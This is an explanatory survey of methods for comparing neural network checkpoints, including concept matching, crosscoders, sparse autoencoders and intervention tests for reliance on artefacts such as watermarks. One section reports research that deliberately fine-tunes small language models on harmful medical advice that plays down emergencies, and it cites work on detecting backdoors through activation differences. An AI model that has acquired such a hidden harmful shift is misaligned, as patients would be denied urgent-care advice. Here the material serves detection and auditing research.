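1. Take a fully trained base network and find the ten pictures that most activate each unit.
2. Give each unit a position, a list of 30 numbers. An optimisation procedure pulls units together if they share top pictures and pushes randomly paired units apart.
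3. Give each picture a position too, so that the average position of a unit's ten pictures is close to the unit's own.
4. For a unit from any other network or epoch, find its ten top pictures and average their positions.

A new checkpoint requires only the last step. That step took less than an hour on 120,000 ImageNet images, while training ConvNeXt, a recent convolutional network, for one epoch took 1.56 hours.

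Judging a unit by its top ten pictures is risky when an artefact nearly always accompanies an object. If every watermark is on a horse picture, a watermark unit and a horse unit could have the same top ten, and ConceptEvo would put them in the same place.

To check the matching, the researchers recruited 260 people online to complete nine tasks each. In each task, participants saw example patches for six units, five from one ConceptEvo group and one chosen at random, and selected the units that seemed to belong together. The researchers summarised the answers with the area under the ROC curve, which is 1 for perfect separation of group members from random units and 0.5 for guessing. Groups that mixed networks and epochs were only slightly harder to recognise than groups within the base network, scoring 0.86 compared with 0.90.

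Recognisable concepts may still have no effect on a decision, so ConceptEvo also scores how much a unit's change matters for a class. Let ΔZ_n(x) be the change in unit n's activations on picture x between epoch t and a later epoch, with zeros for all other units. Then

S_n(x) = ∇f_t(Z_t(x)) · ΔZ_n(x)

where Z_t(x) is the layer's activations at epoch t and f_t is the rest of the network at that epoch. The importance of the change is the share of the class's pictures for which S_n(x) is positive.

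In VGG16, one unit changed from responding to orange circles to responding to hands, and this change scored 0.92 for the class "bow tie". The researchers found that over 70% of the bow tie pictures showed a person wearing one. A correlation like this could produce a Clever Hans predictor, though the score doesn't show how much the finished network relies on hands.

To test the scores, Park and colleagues divided the units in each layer into four equal groups by importance, then restored one group's earlier activations in the later network and measured accuracy. Across 100 classes and three network designs, restoring the most important group lowered accuracy most. Restoring a random quarter had an effect between those of the second and third groups, and restoring the least important group sometimes raised accuracy. These results are good evidence for the ranking as a whole, but they provide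 little evidence about any single unit because each test restored a quarter of a layer at once.

ConceptEvo also examined a failed training run, in which VGG16 was trained with a learning rate (the size of each weight update) five times the recommended value. The diversity of its concepts, measured by how widely the units' positions were spread (their differential entropy, which can be negative), fell from 1.89 at epoch 3 to 1.48 at epoch 12 and −1.80 at epoch 13. By then, almost every unit in the last convolutional layer responded to backgrounds, and 40 more epochs did not repair the damage. In a well-trained VGG16, diversity rose from 1.10 to 2.09.

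An InceptionV3 network trained with too high a learning rate recovered. Its diversity fell only to 1.32, at epoch 70, and returned to 1.80 by epoch 100. Diversity may therefore help an engineer decide whether to stop a failing run, though two networks are too few to set a threshold. Accuracy also collapsed in both networks, so an engineer tracking accuracy would have noticed that something was wrong.

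To make VGG16 overfit, the researchers removed dropout, a safeguard against overfitting. The model then reached 99% accuracy on the training pictures but only 37% on the test pictures. The researchers also overfitted ConvNeXt and measured how far the average unit moved while training accuracy rose by 25 percentage points.

| Network | Rise in training accuracy | Movement, well trained (× 10⁻⁴) | Movement, overfitted (× 10⁻⁴) | Difference |
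|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 25% to 50% | 2.08 | 1.94 | −7% |
| VGG16 | 50% to 75% | 2.90 | 1.76 | −39% |
| ConvNeXt | 25% to 50% | 1.49 | 1.48 | −1% |
| ConvNeXt | 50% to 75% | 1.33 | 1.27 | −5% |

Park and colleagues conclude that overfitting slows the evolution of concepts, but only one of the four differences is large, and the ConvNeXt gaps could easily be variation between runs. "Slower" is also a loose description, because the figures measure movement per gain in accuracy, not per epoch.

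### Concepts that one model lacks

ConceptEvo matches one unit with another, but a concept may be spread over many units. Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025), in *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts*, avoid this problem by testing whether any weighted combination of one model's units can reproduce a concept from the other. Their method, RSVC, compares two models on one class at a time:

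1. Collect the pictures that either model assigns to the class and cut them into patches.
2. Run the patches through model 1 and put the activations of one layer in a table A₁, with a row for each patch and a column for each unit.
3. Factor the table as A₁ ≈ U₁W₁. Each of the ten rows of W₁ is a concept, and U₁ records how strongly each concept is present in each patch.
4. Run the same patches through model 2 and fit a linear regression that predicts U₁ from its activations A₂. A penalty on the weights keeps the number of units in use small.
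5. For each concept, calculate the correlation between the predicted and actual values.

A correlation near 1 means model 2 also has the concept, and a correlation near 0 means the concept is unique to model 1. Repeating the steps with the models switched finds concepts unique to model 2. If two networks differ only in the order of their units, the regression can undo the reordering, so every correlation can reach 1.

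The researchers tested RSVC on an artefact they had planted. They trained two ResNet-18 networks to recognise North American birds. For the first, they put a small pink square on 70% of the pictures of one species, the common eider. For the second, they put it on half the pictures of every species, so it carried no information about the species. Both networks were about 34% accurate on test pictures in which every eider had the square.

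RSVC found the difference between the networks. One of the first network's concepts responded to the pink square, and its correlation with the second network's prediction was about 0. Two other concepts had high correlations, so RSVC did not treat every concept as different. RSVC had to cut the pictures into patches because every eider picture had the square. Most patches did not have it, so the method could separate the square from the bird.

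The test was favourable to RSVC in one way, because the second network had apparently learned to discard the square altogether. In the experiments by Qiu and colleagues, networks often kept representing a spurious feature after learning the core one. RSVC would probably find a high correlation for such a feature and list it as shared, even if only one network relied on it much.

RSVC therefore also estimates each concept's importance, by applying integrated gradients to concepts instead of pixels. In four pairs of larger models, most concepts had correlations above 0.6, but a few were both important and hard to predict from the other model. For the class "barbell", for example, ResNet-50 had a concept for hands lifting a barbell. The best prediction of this concept from a small vision transformer was too high for pictures of weight plates and too low for pictures of people. Looking only at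 the top pictures could have been misleading here, because two concepts can share their strongest examples and differ on the rest.

### Pictures that only one model groups together

RSVC extracts concepts from each model separately and then compares them. When two checkpoints are very similar, both extractions may return nearly the same list. RDX, introduced in *Representational Difference Explanations* (Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona, 2025), instead searches directly for images that are close together in one model's representation and far apart in the other's.

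It starts by running the same n pictures through models A and B. For each picture i, it ranks all the others by distance, so that D_A(i, j) = 1 means that j is the nearest neighbour of i in model A. Ranks make the two models comparable even if one produces much larger activations. The difference between the models is then

G(i, j) = tanh(γ × (D_A(i, j) − D_B(i, j)) / min(D_A(i, j), D_B(i, j)))

Dividing by the smaller rank gives more weight to pairs of pictures that at least one model ranks as similar. With γ = 0.1, a pair at rank 1 in A and rank 101 in B gets tanh(−10), or almost −1. A pair at ranks 500 and 600 also differs by 100 places but gets only −0.02.

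RDX turns each value G into a link of strength exp(−5G), about 148 for the first pair and 1.1 for the second. It averages each pair's links in both directions and applies spectral clustering, which SpRAy uses to sort heatmaps. It then shows the user nine pictures from each cluster.

One test compared two checkpoints of a small network trained to recognise handwritten 3s, 5s and 8s, one from epoch 1 (94% accurate) and one from epoch 5 (98% accurate). A standard factorisation method produced nearly identical sets of example pictures for both, because it showed the clearest examples of each concept, which both checkpoints handled well. RDX showed oddly written 3s, 5s and 8s that only the earlier checkpoint grouped together. It also found difficult 3s and 5s that only the later checkpoint grouped correctly.

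Other tests introduced specific differences, such as training one network with every 5 labelled as a 3. RDX showed the expected mixtures of digits. In further comparisons of this kind, at most two of the six groups from the older methods concerned the known difference. The researchers also found that, in the comparison with the relabelled 5s, at least 80% of the pairs of pictures in RDX groups were closer in the intended model than in the other, in both directions. This measure is not fully independent of the method, because RDX selects pictures by the same difference in ranks. The researchers also warn that two methods can have similar scores when only one focuses on the known difference.

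Two results on real photographs are closer to the case in which accuracy barely moves. The researchers compared DINO and DINOv2, two image models trained without labels, on photographs of three kinds of primate. Linear classifiers fitted to the models' representations were 91.8% and 92.1% accurate. But several groups of images unique to DINO shared a setting, such as fencing or distant branches, while those unique to DINOv2 mostly shared a type of animal. The researchers also compared CLIP with a version fine-tuned on wildlife photographs, using pictures of crows and ravens. Accuracy went from 79.0% to 78.7%, but RDX found a group of footprints only in the original and a group of crows in urban settings only in the fine-tuned version.

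RDX can first fit a linear transformation that makes the two representations as similar as possible. This removes differences that a later layer could easily undo, but it can also remove evidence of a bias. When the researchers aligned the two CLIP models on pictures of maple trees, a group of trees in autumn colours disappeared from the results. Both models could represent autumn colours, but the colours were prominent in only one model's representation. If fine-tuning makes an existing watermark feature much stronger, alignment could also hide that change, so it is worth running RDX both with and without alignment.

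### Dictionaries for successive versions

Sparse autoencoders, now common in language model research, are another way to compare versions of an image model. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions, each of which is a candidate concept.

The obvious approach is to build one dictionary and use it for every version of the model. In *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026) tried this on CLIP before and after fine-tuning it on ImageNet.

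| Version of CLIP | Variance the dictionary fails to explain | Overlap with original features |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.22 | 1.00 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 1.28 | 0.19 |
| Fine-tuning with a penalty on any change in the representation | 0.23 | 0.67 |
| Fine-tuning with a penalty on new dictionary features | 0.25 | 0.78 |

A value above 1 means that the dictionary does worse than a constant guess. The figures do not establish Morelli and colleagues' conclusion that ordinary fine-tuning erased about 80% of the concepts. As Järve and colleagues explain, an old dictionary can also fail because a feature still exists but has rotated or split. Training a new dictionary for each version avoids that problem, but the new dictionary may not learn a feature that is there. Järve and colleagues therefore used both methods and kept the higher of the two similarity scores for each feature.

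The study followed ordinary training on labelled pictures, not fine-tuning. It found that deeper layers stabilised sooner than shallow ones, and that the share of features specific to a single class rose from 8% at epoch 1 to 33% at epoch 300. The study did not repeat the experiment with different random seeds.

The penalties in the table keep the old dictionary usable, so the engineer can see which concepts changed. In one picture of a pirate ship, the strongest feature before fine-tuning was one for schooners, and the model misclassified the picture as a schooner. After fine-tuning with the penalty on new features, the pirate-ship feature was strongest and the model classified the picture correctly. But this penalty still lets the model strengthen features it already has, so it would not stop CLIP from relying more on printed text, for example.

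Dictionary entries also need checking before being treated as concepts. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared trained dictionaries for CLIP with random ones. Some trained entries in two of the four layers had clearer meanings, but many in the other two were ambiguous, and trained entries were not always clearly different from random ones.

*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) uses an outside model as the common reference. SemanticLens finds the image patches that most activate a unit, runs them through a model such as CLIP, and averages the resulting embeddings. This gives each unit a position in CLIP's embedding space, so an engineer can search for units by typing a word such as "watermark". To compare model M with model N, the method finds the most similar unit in N for each unit in M, and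 averages these similarities.

That average can hide a single new artefact detector. Suppose a later checkpoint has 512 units, of which 511 have perfect matches in the earlier one and the last, a watermark detector, has a best match of 0.4. The average is still 0.999. A list of the units with the worst matches would be more useful. Units that respond to different artefacts will also look alike if CLIP, the reference model, does not distinguish those artefacts.

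### Differences that do not reach the output

These comparisons can all find differences that have no effect on decisions, because the effect of a difference depends on what the later layers do with it. In the two-input network, the first checkpoint multiplies the hidden activations by (1, 0.5). If further training changed a picture's activations by (1, −2), the output would change by 1 − 1 = 0. With the second checkpoint's weights, (0.5, 1.5), the same change would lower the output by 2.5.

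Kondapaneni and colleagues replaced one concept's values in a trained network with values predicted from a second network, then rebuilt the activations and ran the remaining layers. Poorer predictions changed the outputs more when the concept was important, while even poor predictions of unimportant concepts left the outputs almost unchanged.

Results on the maple pictures were mixed. Using RDX, Kondapaneni and colleagues found that only the fine-tuned CLIP model put the autumn leaves of two species into separate, tight groups, yet classifiers built on either model did reasonably well on those pictures. In another group, nine pictures of young trees near rocks and water, the fine-tuned model's classifier got eight right and the original's got four. The researchers acknowledge that linking such groups to performance needs more work, and nine pictures are too few to establish a link.

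Comparing concepts can also miss a change in what a network relies on. The two-input network relies more on the watermark at the second checkpoint, but its hidden units do not change. ConceptEvo would give every unit's change a score of zero, RSVC could predict every concept perfectly, and RDX would find no images grouped differently. Only a measure that includes the output weights, such as concept sensitivity or CRP, would detect the increased reliance.

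## Comparing language models before and after fine-tuning

An image classifier has a fixed list of labels, and someone who looks through enough of its training pictures can list features it might rely on, such as watermarks, borders and backgrounds. Neither is true of a language model, which continues a text one token at a time by assigning a probability to every token in its vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token answers. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule, test very little of this range. For example, fine-tuning on customer-service transcripts might make a model more likely to agree with a user's mistakes, and a benchmark of school science questions would not detect the change.

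A language model might rely on a phrase, a formatting habit, the length of an answer or the tone of a question, much as an image classifier might rely on a watermark, but nobody has a list of such artefacts to check. Researchers therefore often start by looking for what changed inside the model. They usually compare a base model, trained only to predict the next token of general text, with a version fine-tuned on example conversations. Developers often add further stages that reward preferred answers. Post-training refers to all the stages after the base model.

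### Sparse autoencoders and crosscoders

Sparse autoencoders, which Morelli and colleagues used on CLIP, turn a layer's activations a into a list of feature strengths f and back again:

f = ReLU(W_enc a + b_enc)

â = W_dec f + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is one dictionary entry. Training holds the length of each column fixed and minimises ‖a − â‖² + λ Σ f_j. The squared error makes the copy â accurate, and the penalty keeps most strengths f_j at zero.

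With a separate dictionary for each model, the engineer still has to work out which entries correspond. A crosscoder avoids this by learning one dictionary from both models at once. Both models read the same text, and each entry has a single strength f_j but two directions:

h_base ≈ Σ f_j d_j^base + b^base

h_chat ≈ Σ f_j d_j^chat + b^chat

The lengths of the two directions indicate what fine-tuning did to the concept. The usual summary is

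Δ_j = ½ × (1 + (‖d_j^chat‖ − ‖d_j^base‖) / max(‖d_j^chat‖, ‖d_j^base‖))

| Length in base model | Length in fine-tuned model | Δ | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Removed |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | None |
| 1 | 2 | 0.75 | Strengthened |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | Added |

Another design trains an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the difference between the two models' activations, so anything they represent identically cancels out. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) compares this design with a crosscoder on SmolLM2-360M, a small language model with 960 activations per layer. The crosscoder takes all 1,920 activations from both models, while the autoencoder takes only the 960 differences. A feature that goes from strength 0 to 1 and one that goes from 1 to 2 both produce a difference of 1, so the differences alone don't show whether fine-tuning added a feature or strengthened an existing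 one.

Crosscoders can miss small changes. According to *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), their training favours features shared by both models, because these reduce the error for both at once. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) adds that existing versions are not sensitive enough to recover the subtle shifts that fine-tuning on a narrow task produces. A bias that affects a few kinds of prompt is likely to be one of these subtle shifts.

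### False new features in Gemma 2

Crosscoders can also produce the opposite error, making old features look new. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, by training a standard crosscoder on the middle layer with web text and chats. It produced 3,176 entries with Δ above 0.9, the usual sign that chat training had added a concept, but most of them were present in the base model too.

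The errors come from the penalty, f_j × (‖d_j^base‖ + ‖d_j^chat‖). Suppose a concept has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.15 in the base model, and f = 1 whenever it occurs. Training sets the length d of the base direction to minimise (0.15 − d)² + λd. If λ = 0.4, the minimum would be at 0.15 − 0.2 = −0.05, but a length can't be negative, so it becomes zero. The chat direction only shrinks from 1 to 0.8. Δ is therefore 1, and the concept looks new. Minder and colleagues call this "complete shrinkage".

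In "latent decoupling", the crosscoder splits one shared concept into two entries, one for each model. If the concept has strength 1 in both models, the penalty is 1 + 1 = 2 for either a shared entry or the split pair, so it does not favor the shared entry. The researchers found such pairs, in which a chat-only direction was identical to a base-only one.

To detect both errors, they measured how well a supposedly new entry explains the base model's activations. For each model, they found the factor β that brings β × f_j × d_j^chat closest to that model's activations, then took the ratio ν = β_base/β_chat, which should be near zero for a genuinely new concept. In the shrinkage example, β_base is 0.15/0.8 and β_chat is 1/0.8, so ν is 0.15, the concept's true relative strength.

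Their remedy, BatchTopK, replaces the penalty with a budget. It keeps only the strongest entries across a batch of texts, about 100 per token on average. Training no longer pushes short directions to zero, and a split pair uses two places in the budget instead of the one a shared entry needs. Most of the BatchTopK crosscoder's chat-only entries passed the ratio test.

The researchers then tested whether the entries affect the output. They added the chat-model contributions of chosen entries to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured how far the output probabilities were from the real chat model's. Adding the contributions of all the entries closed 59% of the gap over full answers and 78% over nine tokens near the start. When they split the 3,176 BatchTopK entries with the highest Δ into two halves by Δ, the higher half closed 50%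 of the early gap and the lower half closed 6%. In the standard crosscoder, a high Δ did not identify the entries that mattered to the output.

BatchTopK's chat-only entries included several related to refusing requests, one to false statements by the user and one to questions about the model's own feelings. About 40% of these entries responded mainly to the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. But both crosscoders missed much of what had changed. Over full answers, transferring the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to rebuild closed slightly more of the gap between the two models than transferring the part it captured.

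The method also can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that now responds to different texts. Like the concept comparisons for image models, it can miss a change in how later layers use a shared feature.

### Explaining the change itself

A list of features that changed during fine-tuning doesn't show whether they caused a change in behaviour. Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* that explanation methods should explain the change itself. An explanation of the fine-tuned model alone can't show whether the model relied on a feature before fine-tuning. Subtracting the earlier explanation from the later one shows what differs, but not whether the difference matters for the behaviour, or whether it is specific to this fine-tuning or would follow from any further training.

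They define a behavioural shift with a metric B, such as the share of prompts on which a model gives a certain kind of advice. If M_t is the model after intervention number t, a shift occurs when

|B(M_t) − B(M_(t−1))| > ε

where ε is a threshold chosen for the application. Their illustration uses invented numbers. Three successive versions of a medical assistant recommend urgent care in 85%, 90% and 20% of emergencies. With a threshold of 10 points, the rise to 90% is not a shift and the fall to 20% is.

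The explanation then has to take account of both models and the intervention between them. Ciaperoni and colleagues set ten requirements for it:

| Group | Requirement | What it demands |
|---|---|---|
| Comparability | Aligned measurement | The same prompts, probes and settings for both models |
| | Localisation | A place in the network where the change occurs |
| | Contrastive relevance | Differences that go with the shift in behaviour |
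| Validity | Robustness | The same result with reworded prompts and new random seeds |
| | Specificity | A comparison with a placebo intervention |
| Actionability | Causal verifiability | A test that alters the suspected cause |
| | Operability | A way to correct the behaviour with little other damage |
| Monitoring | Onset localisation | The checkpoint at which the cause first appears |
| | Traceability | Records that link each claim to data and settings |
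| | Clarity | A plain separation of correlation from causal evidence |

The most useful addition is a placebo, which is an unrelated or harmless fine-tuning run. Any further training changes a network somewhat, so a difference between two checkpoints means little until the engineer knows how much the placebo changes the network.

### The medical-advice experiment

Ciaperoni and colleagues tried out their requirements on a real model, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on harmful medical advice that played down symptoms. For the placebo, they fine-tuned the same model in the same way on correct advice. They then counted how often each version recommended urgent care in 93 emergencies, by searching the answers for set phrases. These figures are measured:

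| Version | Recommended urgent care | Prompts out of 93 |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 29.0% | 27 |
| After fine-tuning on harmful advice | 10.8% | 10 |
| The same, with one layer's activations restored | 22.6% | 21 |

The rate fell by 18.3 points, with a 95% interval from 8.6 to 29.0 points. The placebo caused no significant change. The starting rate of 29% seems low for emergencies, and the phrase search may have missed some recommendations, but the search was the same for every version.

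The researchers used integrated gradients to score each word in one prompt about a headache. In the fine-tuned model, "headache" had the highest score, which suggests nothing unusual. But the score for "mild" had increased the most from the original model, with all three random seeds. This fits the harmful training data, though it is only a difference between attributions.

The causal evidence comes from activation patching, which copies activations from one model into another as it runs. The two models' activations differed most in the third-to-last layer. Copying the original model's activations for that layer into the fine-tuned model restored 11 of the 17 lost urgent-care recommendations, while copying an early layer brought no significant recovery. Copying the third-to-last layer in the opposite direction lowered the original model's urgent-care recommendation rate by 18.3 points. A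 separate language model that graded the answers for safety gave the patched model 3.73 out of 5, slightly above the original's 3.57, so the repair was complete by that metric even though six of the lost recommendations were still missing.

They also trained one sparse autoencoder on activations from both models. Among the 20 features that changed most, eight had weakened. None of these eight was among the fine-tuned model's 20 most active features, so someone who examined only that model would not have noticed them. A feature labeled as acute injuries weakened, as one would expect, but one labeled as poisoning and traumatic injuries grew stronger.

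In another experiment, Llama-3.1-8B recommended urgent care in 46.2% of the emergencies before the harmful fine-tuning and 2.2% after it. A placebo version, fine-tuned on creative writing, did so in 48.4%. Adding the words "but it's probably something serious" significantly raised the original model's rate but hardly affected the harmful version's. The placebo version's rate did not change significantly either, so the harmful version's apparent insensitivity to such warnings could be a side effect of fine-tuning on almost anything, rather than a result of the harmful advice.

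Finding the right layer was harder in the three larger models. Their activations differed most in the last layer, where copying them trivially reproduces the original answers. The researchers tried another similarity measure, but it identified a usable layer in only one of the three. They chose the layer for the other two partly by hand. Patching worked in all of them, but finding the layer still took a good deal of judgement.

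### When no metric has moved

The framework starts from a measured change in behaviour, so it does not cover cases where every available score stays the same. Checkpoints A and B from the watermark example have accuracies of 94.0% and 94.15%, so by the definition above no shift has occurred. Accuracy on the minority group shifts by 54 points, but an engineer would choose that metric only after suspecting the watermark.

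The requirement of contrastive relevance can make this worse because it gives less weight to internal differences that also appear when behaviour is stable. If the metric can't detect the bias, behaviour will seem stable and the engineer will set aside the difference that matters. Ciaperoni and colleagues reject evaluation that lacks explanation, partly because a model may pass an audit and then fail after a minor update. The same objection applies to their decision to start from a measured shift, since a model that has passed its audit doesn't have one.

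Reversing the order of the steps would extend the framework to this case:

1. Run both models on the same texts and list the internal features that changed most, for instance with a crosscoder. Explanation drift, so far used on small text classifiers, could also show which checkpoints to compare.
2. For each feature, collect texts in which it is strongly active and write matched versions without it.
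3. Measure how differently the two models respond to each pair. This difference becomes the metric B.
4. If B has moved, confirm it on new texts, then apply the ten requirements.

The third step needs a correction for the number of features tested. If an engineer tested all 3,176 of Gemma's supposedly new features at the usual 5% significance level, about 159 would appear significant by chance even if none had any effect.

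### How much of a layer the output needs

Many internal differences never affect the output, so starting from them will produce many false leads. Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, measured how little of a layer is enough to preserve a model's predictions. They examined six layers in each of seven language models, which had up to about a billion parameters, at eight checkpoints. The checkpoints came from pretraining, so the study is only indirectly relevant to fine-tuning.

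They split each layer's activations into components, using four standard methods of factorisation, and gave every component i a weight z_i between 0 and 1. The rebuilt activation is

â = b + Σ z_i u_i v_i

where v_i is the component's direction, u_i its strength and b a constant. They chose the weights by minimising a loss plus a penalty on Σ z_i, put the rebuilt activations into the model, and tested it on 3,000 new texts. The loss defined what the weights had to preserve:

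| What the weights preserve | Share of total weight kept | Activation error | Loss of accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The activations themselves | 73.0% | 0.215 | 0.37 |
| What a simple readout can decode | 83.4% | 0.270 | 0.47 |
| The model's own output | 6.6% | 0.959 | 0.80 |
| The final checkpoint's activations | 28.6% | 1.006 | 2.68 |

Replacing every activation with the average gives an activation error of 1. The weights chosen to preserve the output did barely better than that, yet the model's accuracy at predicting tokens fell by less than a point. This can happen if, for example, the activation is (10, 1) and the later layers use only the second number. Setting the first number to zero then removes 99% of the squared length but leaves the output unchanged. A large difference between two models' activations is therefore weak evidence that they behave differently, and even a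 small difference may matter a great deal if it is in a direction the later layers use.

The 6.6% figure probably makes the result look stronger than it is. Each test replaced the output of a single block, and information in a language model can also bypass a block. In the ModernCamemBERT model, 31% of the output-preserving selections had no component with a weight above 0.5, so the block was apparently almost unnecessary for these texts. The study also used only one penalty setting, and smaller selections reduced accuracy more.

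The disturbance to the output grew from earlier to later checkpoints in the three Pythia models (rank correlations of 0.83 to 1.00) but shrank in EuroBERT-210M (−0.79 to −0.62). Bernas and colleagues had one training run per model and did not follow individual concepts, so their results don't show when a particular concept became sufficient.

### Information that the answer does not use

Post-training can also change a model's answer when the information needed was already available in the model. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared six base models with their post-trained versions on two kinds of judgement. In each case, Laubrock trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the answer from the model's activations, and compared the probe's answer with the model's.

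The measure is sensitivity, d′. A d′ of 1 means that an AI-written text gets a higher "AI" score than a human-written one about 76% of the time. Guessing gives a d′ of 0, and d′ is negative if human-written texts tend to get the higher scores.

One task was to judge whether a German text came from a person or an AI. The median probe scored between 1.35 and 3.70, depending on the collection of texts, but many of the models' answers were close to chance or below it. Post-training lowered the sensitivity of the answers by 0.34 on average (95% interval 0.11 to 0.56), but sensitivity fell with all three wordings of the prompt in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and collection.

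On negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", post-training mostly helped. The highest possible score was 4.54.

| Model | Answers, base | Answers, post-trained | Probe, base | Probe, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.88 | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.80 | 3.10 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.34 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.97 | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
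| OLMo 3 7B Think | 4.54 | 3.80 | 4.54 | 4.31 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |

The first four base models represented whether the statement was true but did not use this information properly in their answers. The two Gemma base models seldom answered "True" or "False", so their scores are less certain. Comparing probes before and after fine-tuning would have shown almost no change in any of the six models.

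Laubrock used activation patching to locate the effect of post-training. In the authorship task, fine-tuning on example conversations had lowered Apertus's score from 0.43 to −0.04. Copying the base model's activations for the text into the fine-tuned model, halfway through the network, did not raise the score (−0.11). Copying the activations for the question after the text restored it to 0.41. By that depth, fine-tuning had changed how the model drew information from the text rather than how it represented the text.

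In OLMo 2, however, fine-tuning also changed the representation, since the fine-tuned model's activations for the negated statement alone transferred 82% of the improvement at layer 12. In Apertus, the text's activations also carried part of the authorship change in the lower layers.

The closest example of an acquired artefact bias comes from a training experiment. Laubrock fine-tuned OLMo 2 on 20,000 ordinary conversations and about 2,000 judgements of whether a person or an AI wrote a news article. One version was trained on correct labels and another on random ones.

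| Test texts | d′ after correct labels | d′ after random labels |
|---|---|---|
| News from the same source as the training articles | 4.28 | 0.13 |
| Articles from a local newspaper | 2.18 | −0.06 |
| Textbook summaries | 1.39 | 0.03 |
| Short chat messages | −0.58 | −0.21 |

The model trained on correct labels was almost perfect at detecting AI writing in held-out news but worse than chance on chat messages. Some features that mark AI writing in news mark human writing in chats. A probe fitted to news in the base model also ranked the chats in the wrong order, and its scores correlated at 0.68 with the fine-tuned model's answers to individual chats. After training on random labels, the correlation was 0.04. A probe fitted to the chats worked nearly as well after fine-tuning (1.32) as before (1.42), so the model had kept the information it needed to classify chats but was relying on the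 cues from news.

Validation on held-out news would not have revealed this. The experiment does not explain why official post-training made authorship judgements worse, because fine-tuning on the 20,000 conversations alone, about 2% of OLMo 2's official data, did not reproduce the decline.

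## Does a changed explanation mean changed reliance?

Attributions, concept comparisons and crosscoders can miss a real change in what a network relies on, or indicate a change that did not happen. To check them, researchers need to measure reliance without using the explanation, so they change the artefact itself, or the network's internal representation of it, and record how the output changes.

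### Four intervention tests

Let f(x) be a network's score for "horse" on picture x. Let T be an edit that pastes a watermark into a picture, and R an edit that erases one. Researchers use four main tests, each of which gives a positive number if the watermark raises the score:

- Insert the watermark into clean pictures and average f(T(x)) − f(x).
- Remove it from watermarked pictures and average f(x) − f(R(x)).
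- Show it alone on a plain background b and calculate f(T(b)) − f(b).
- Erase the watermark's direction v from one layer's activations a, and average g(a) − g(a − (a·v/‖v‖²)v), where g is the part of the network after that layer.

To measure a change in reliance, an engineer runs the same test on the same pictures at both checkpoints and subtracts one result from the other.

The two-input network from the heatmap examples has hidden units a₁ and a₂. Its output is a₁ + 0.5a₂ at the first checkpoint and 0.5a₁ + 1.5a₂ at the second.

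| Picture | Score, first checkpoint | Score, second checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Horse and watermark | 5 | 5 |
| Horse only | 3 | 1.5 |
| Watermark only | 2.5 | 5 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

The watermark's direction is (1, 2), as in the concept example. The tests then give these effects:

| Test | First checkpoint | Second checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Insert into a clean horse picture | 5 − 3 = 2 | 5 − 1.5 = 3.5 |
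| Remove from a watermarked horse picture | 5 − 3 = 2 | 5 − 1.5 = 3.5 |
| Show alone | 2.5 − 0 = 2.5 | 5 − 0 = 5 |
| Erase the direction in a watermarked horse picture | 5 − 1.8 = 3.2 | 5 − (−0.6) = 5.6 |

All four tests show that reliance on the watermark has grown. Insertion and removal agree because each edit exactly undoes the other. In a real photograph, removal is harder because someone has to guess what was behind the watermark. The watermark has a larger effect when it appears alone, because the horse partly suppresses a₂. The result of a test therefore depends on what else is in the picture.

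The result also depends on whether the engineer records scores or labels. Suppose the network answers "horse" when the score is above 2.75. At the first checkpoint, pasting a watermark into an empty picture raises the score by 2.5 but leaves the label unchanged. At the second, the same edit changes the label to "horse". An engineer who recorded only labels would see the share that changed go from 0% to 100% and miss the reliance that already existed at the first checkpoint.

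### When the edit disturbs the network

Erasing the direction gives larger numbers than removing the watermark, and the excess is damage caused by the edit. The edit changes the activations for the watermarked horse from (4, 2) to (2.4, −1.2). A ReLU unit cannot output a negative number, so the later layers get an input unlike any they received in training.

Applying the same edit to a clean horse picture, which has no watermark to erase, measures the damage. Its activations (3, 0) also become (2.4, −1.2), and the score falls by 1.2 at the first checkpoint and 2.1 at the second. The horse's direction, (3, −1), is not at right angles to the watermark's, so the edit also removes part of the horse's signal. Subtracting these falls from the watermarked picture's falls of 3.2 and 5.6 gives 2 and 3.5, the same results as the removal test. The correction is exact here only because the edit gives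 both pictures the same activations.

In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) erased the directions for eight patterns of sentiment words from a BERT model they had fine-tuned to classify film reviews. Its accuracy fell from 92.07% to 72.22%. But the model's output hardly changed when they edited the reviews themselves to remove each pattern while preserving the overall sentiment. They conclude that the internal edit had destroyed a broad representation of sentiment that the task needed. Someone who saw only the 20-point fall could have wrongly concluded that the model relied heavily on a few words.

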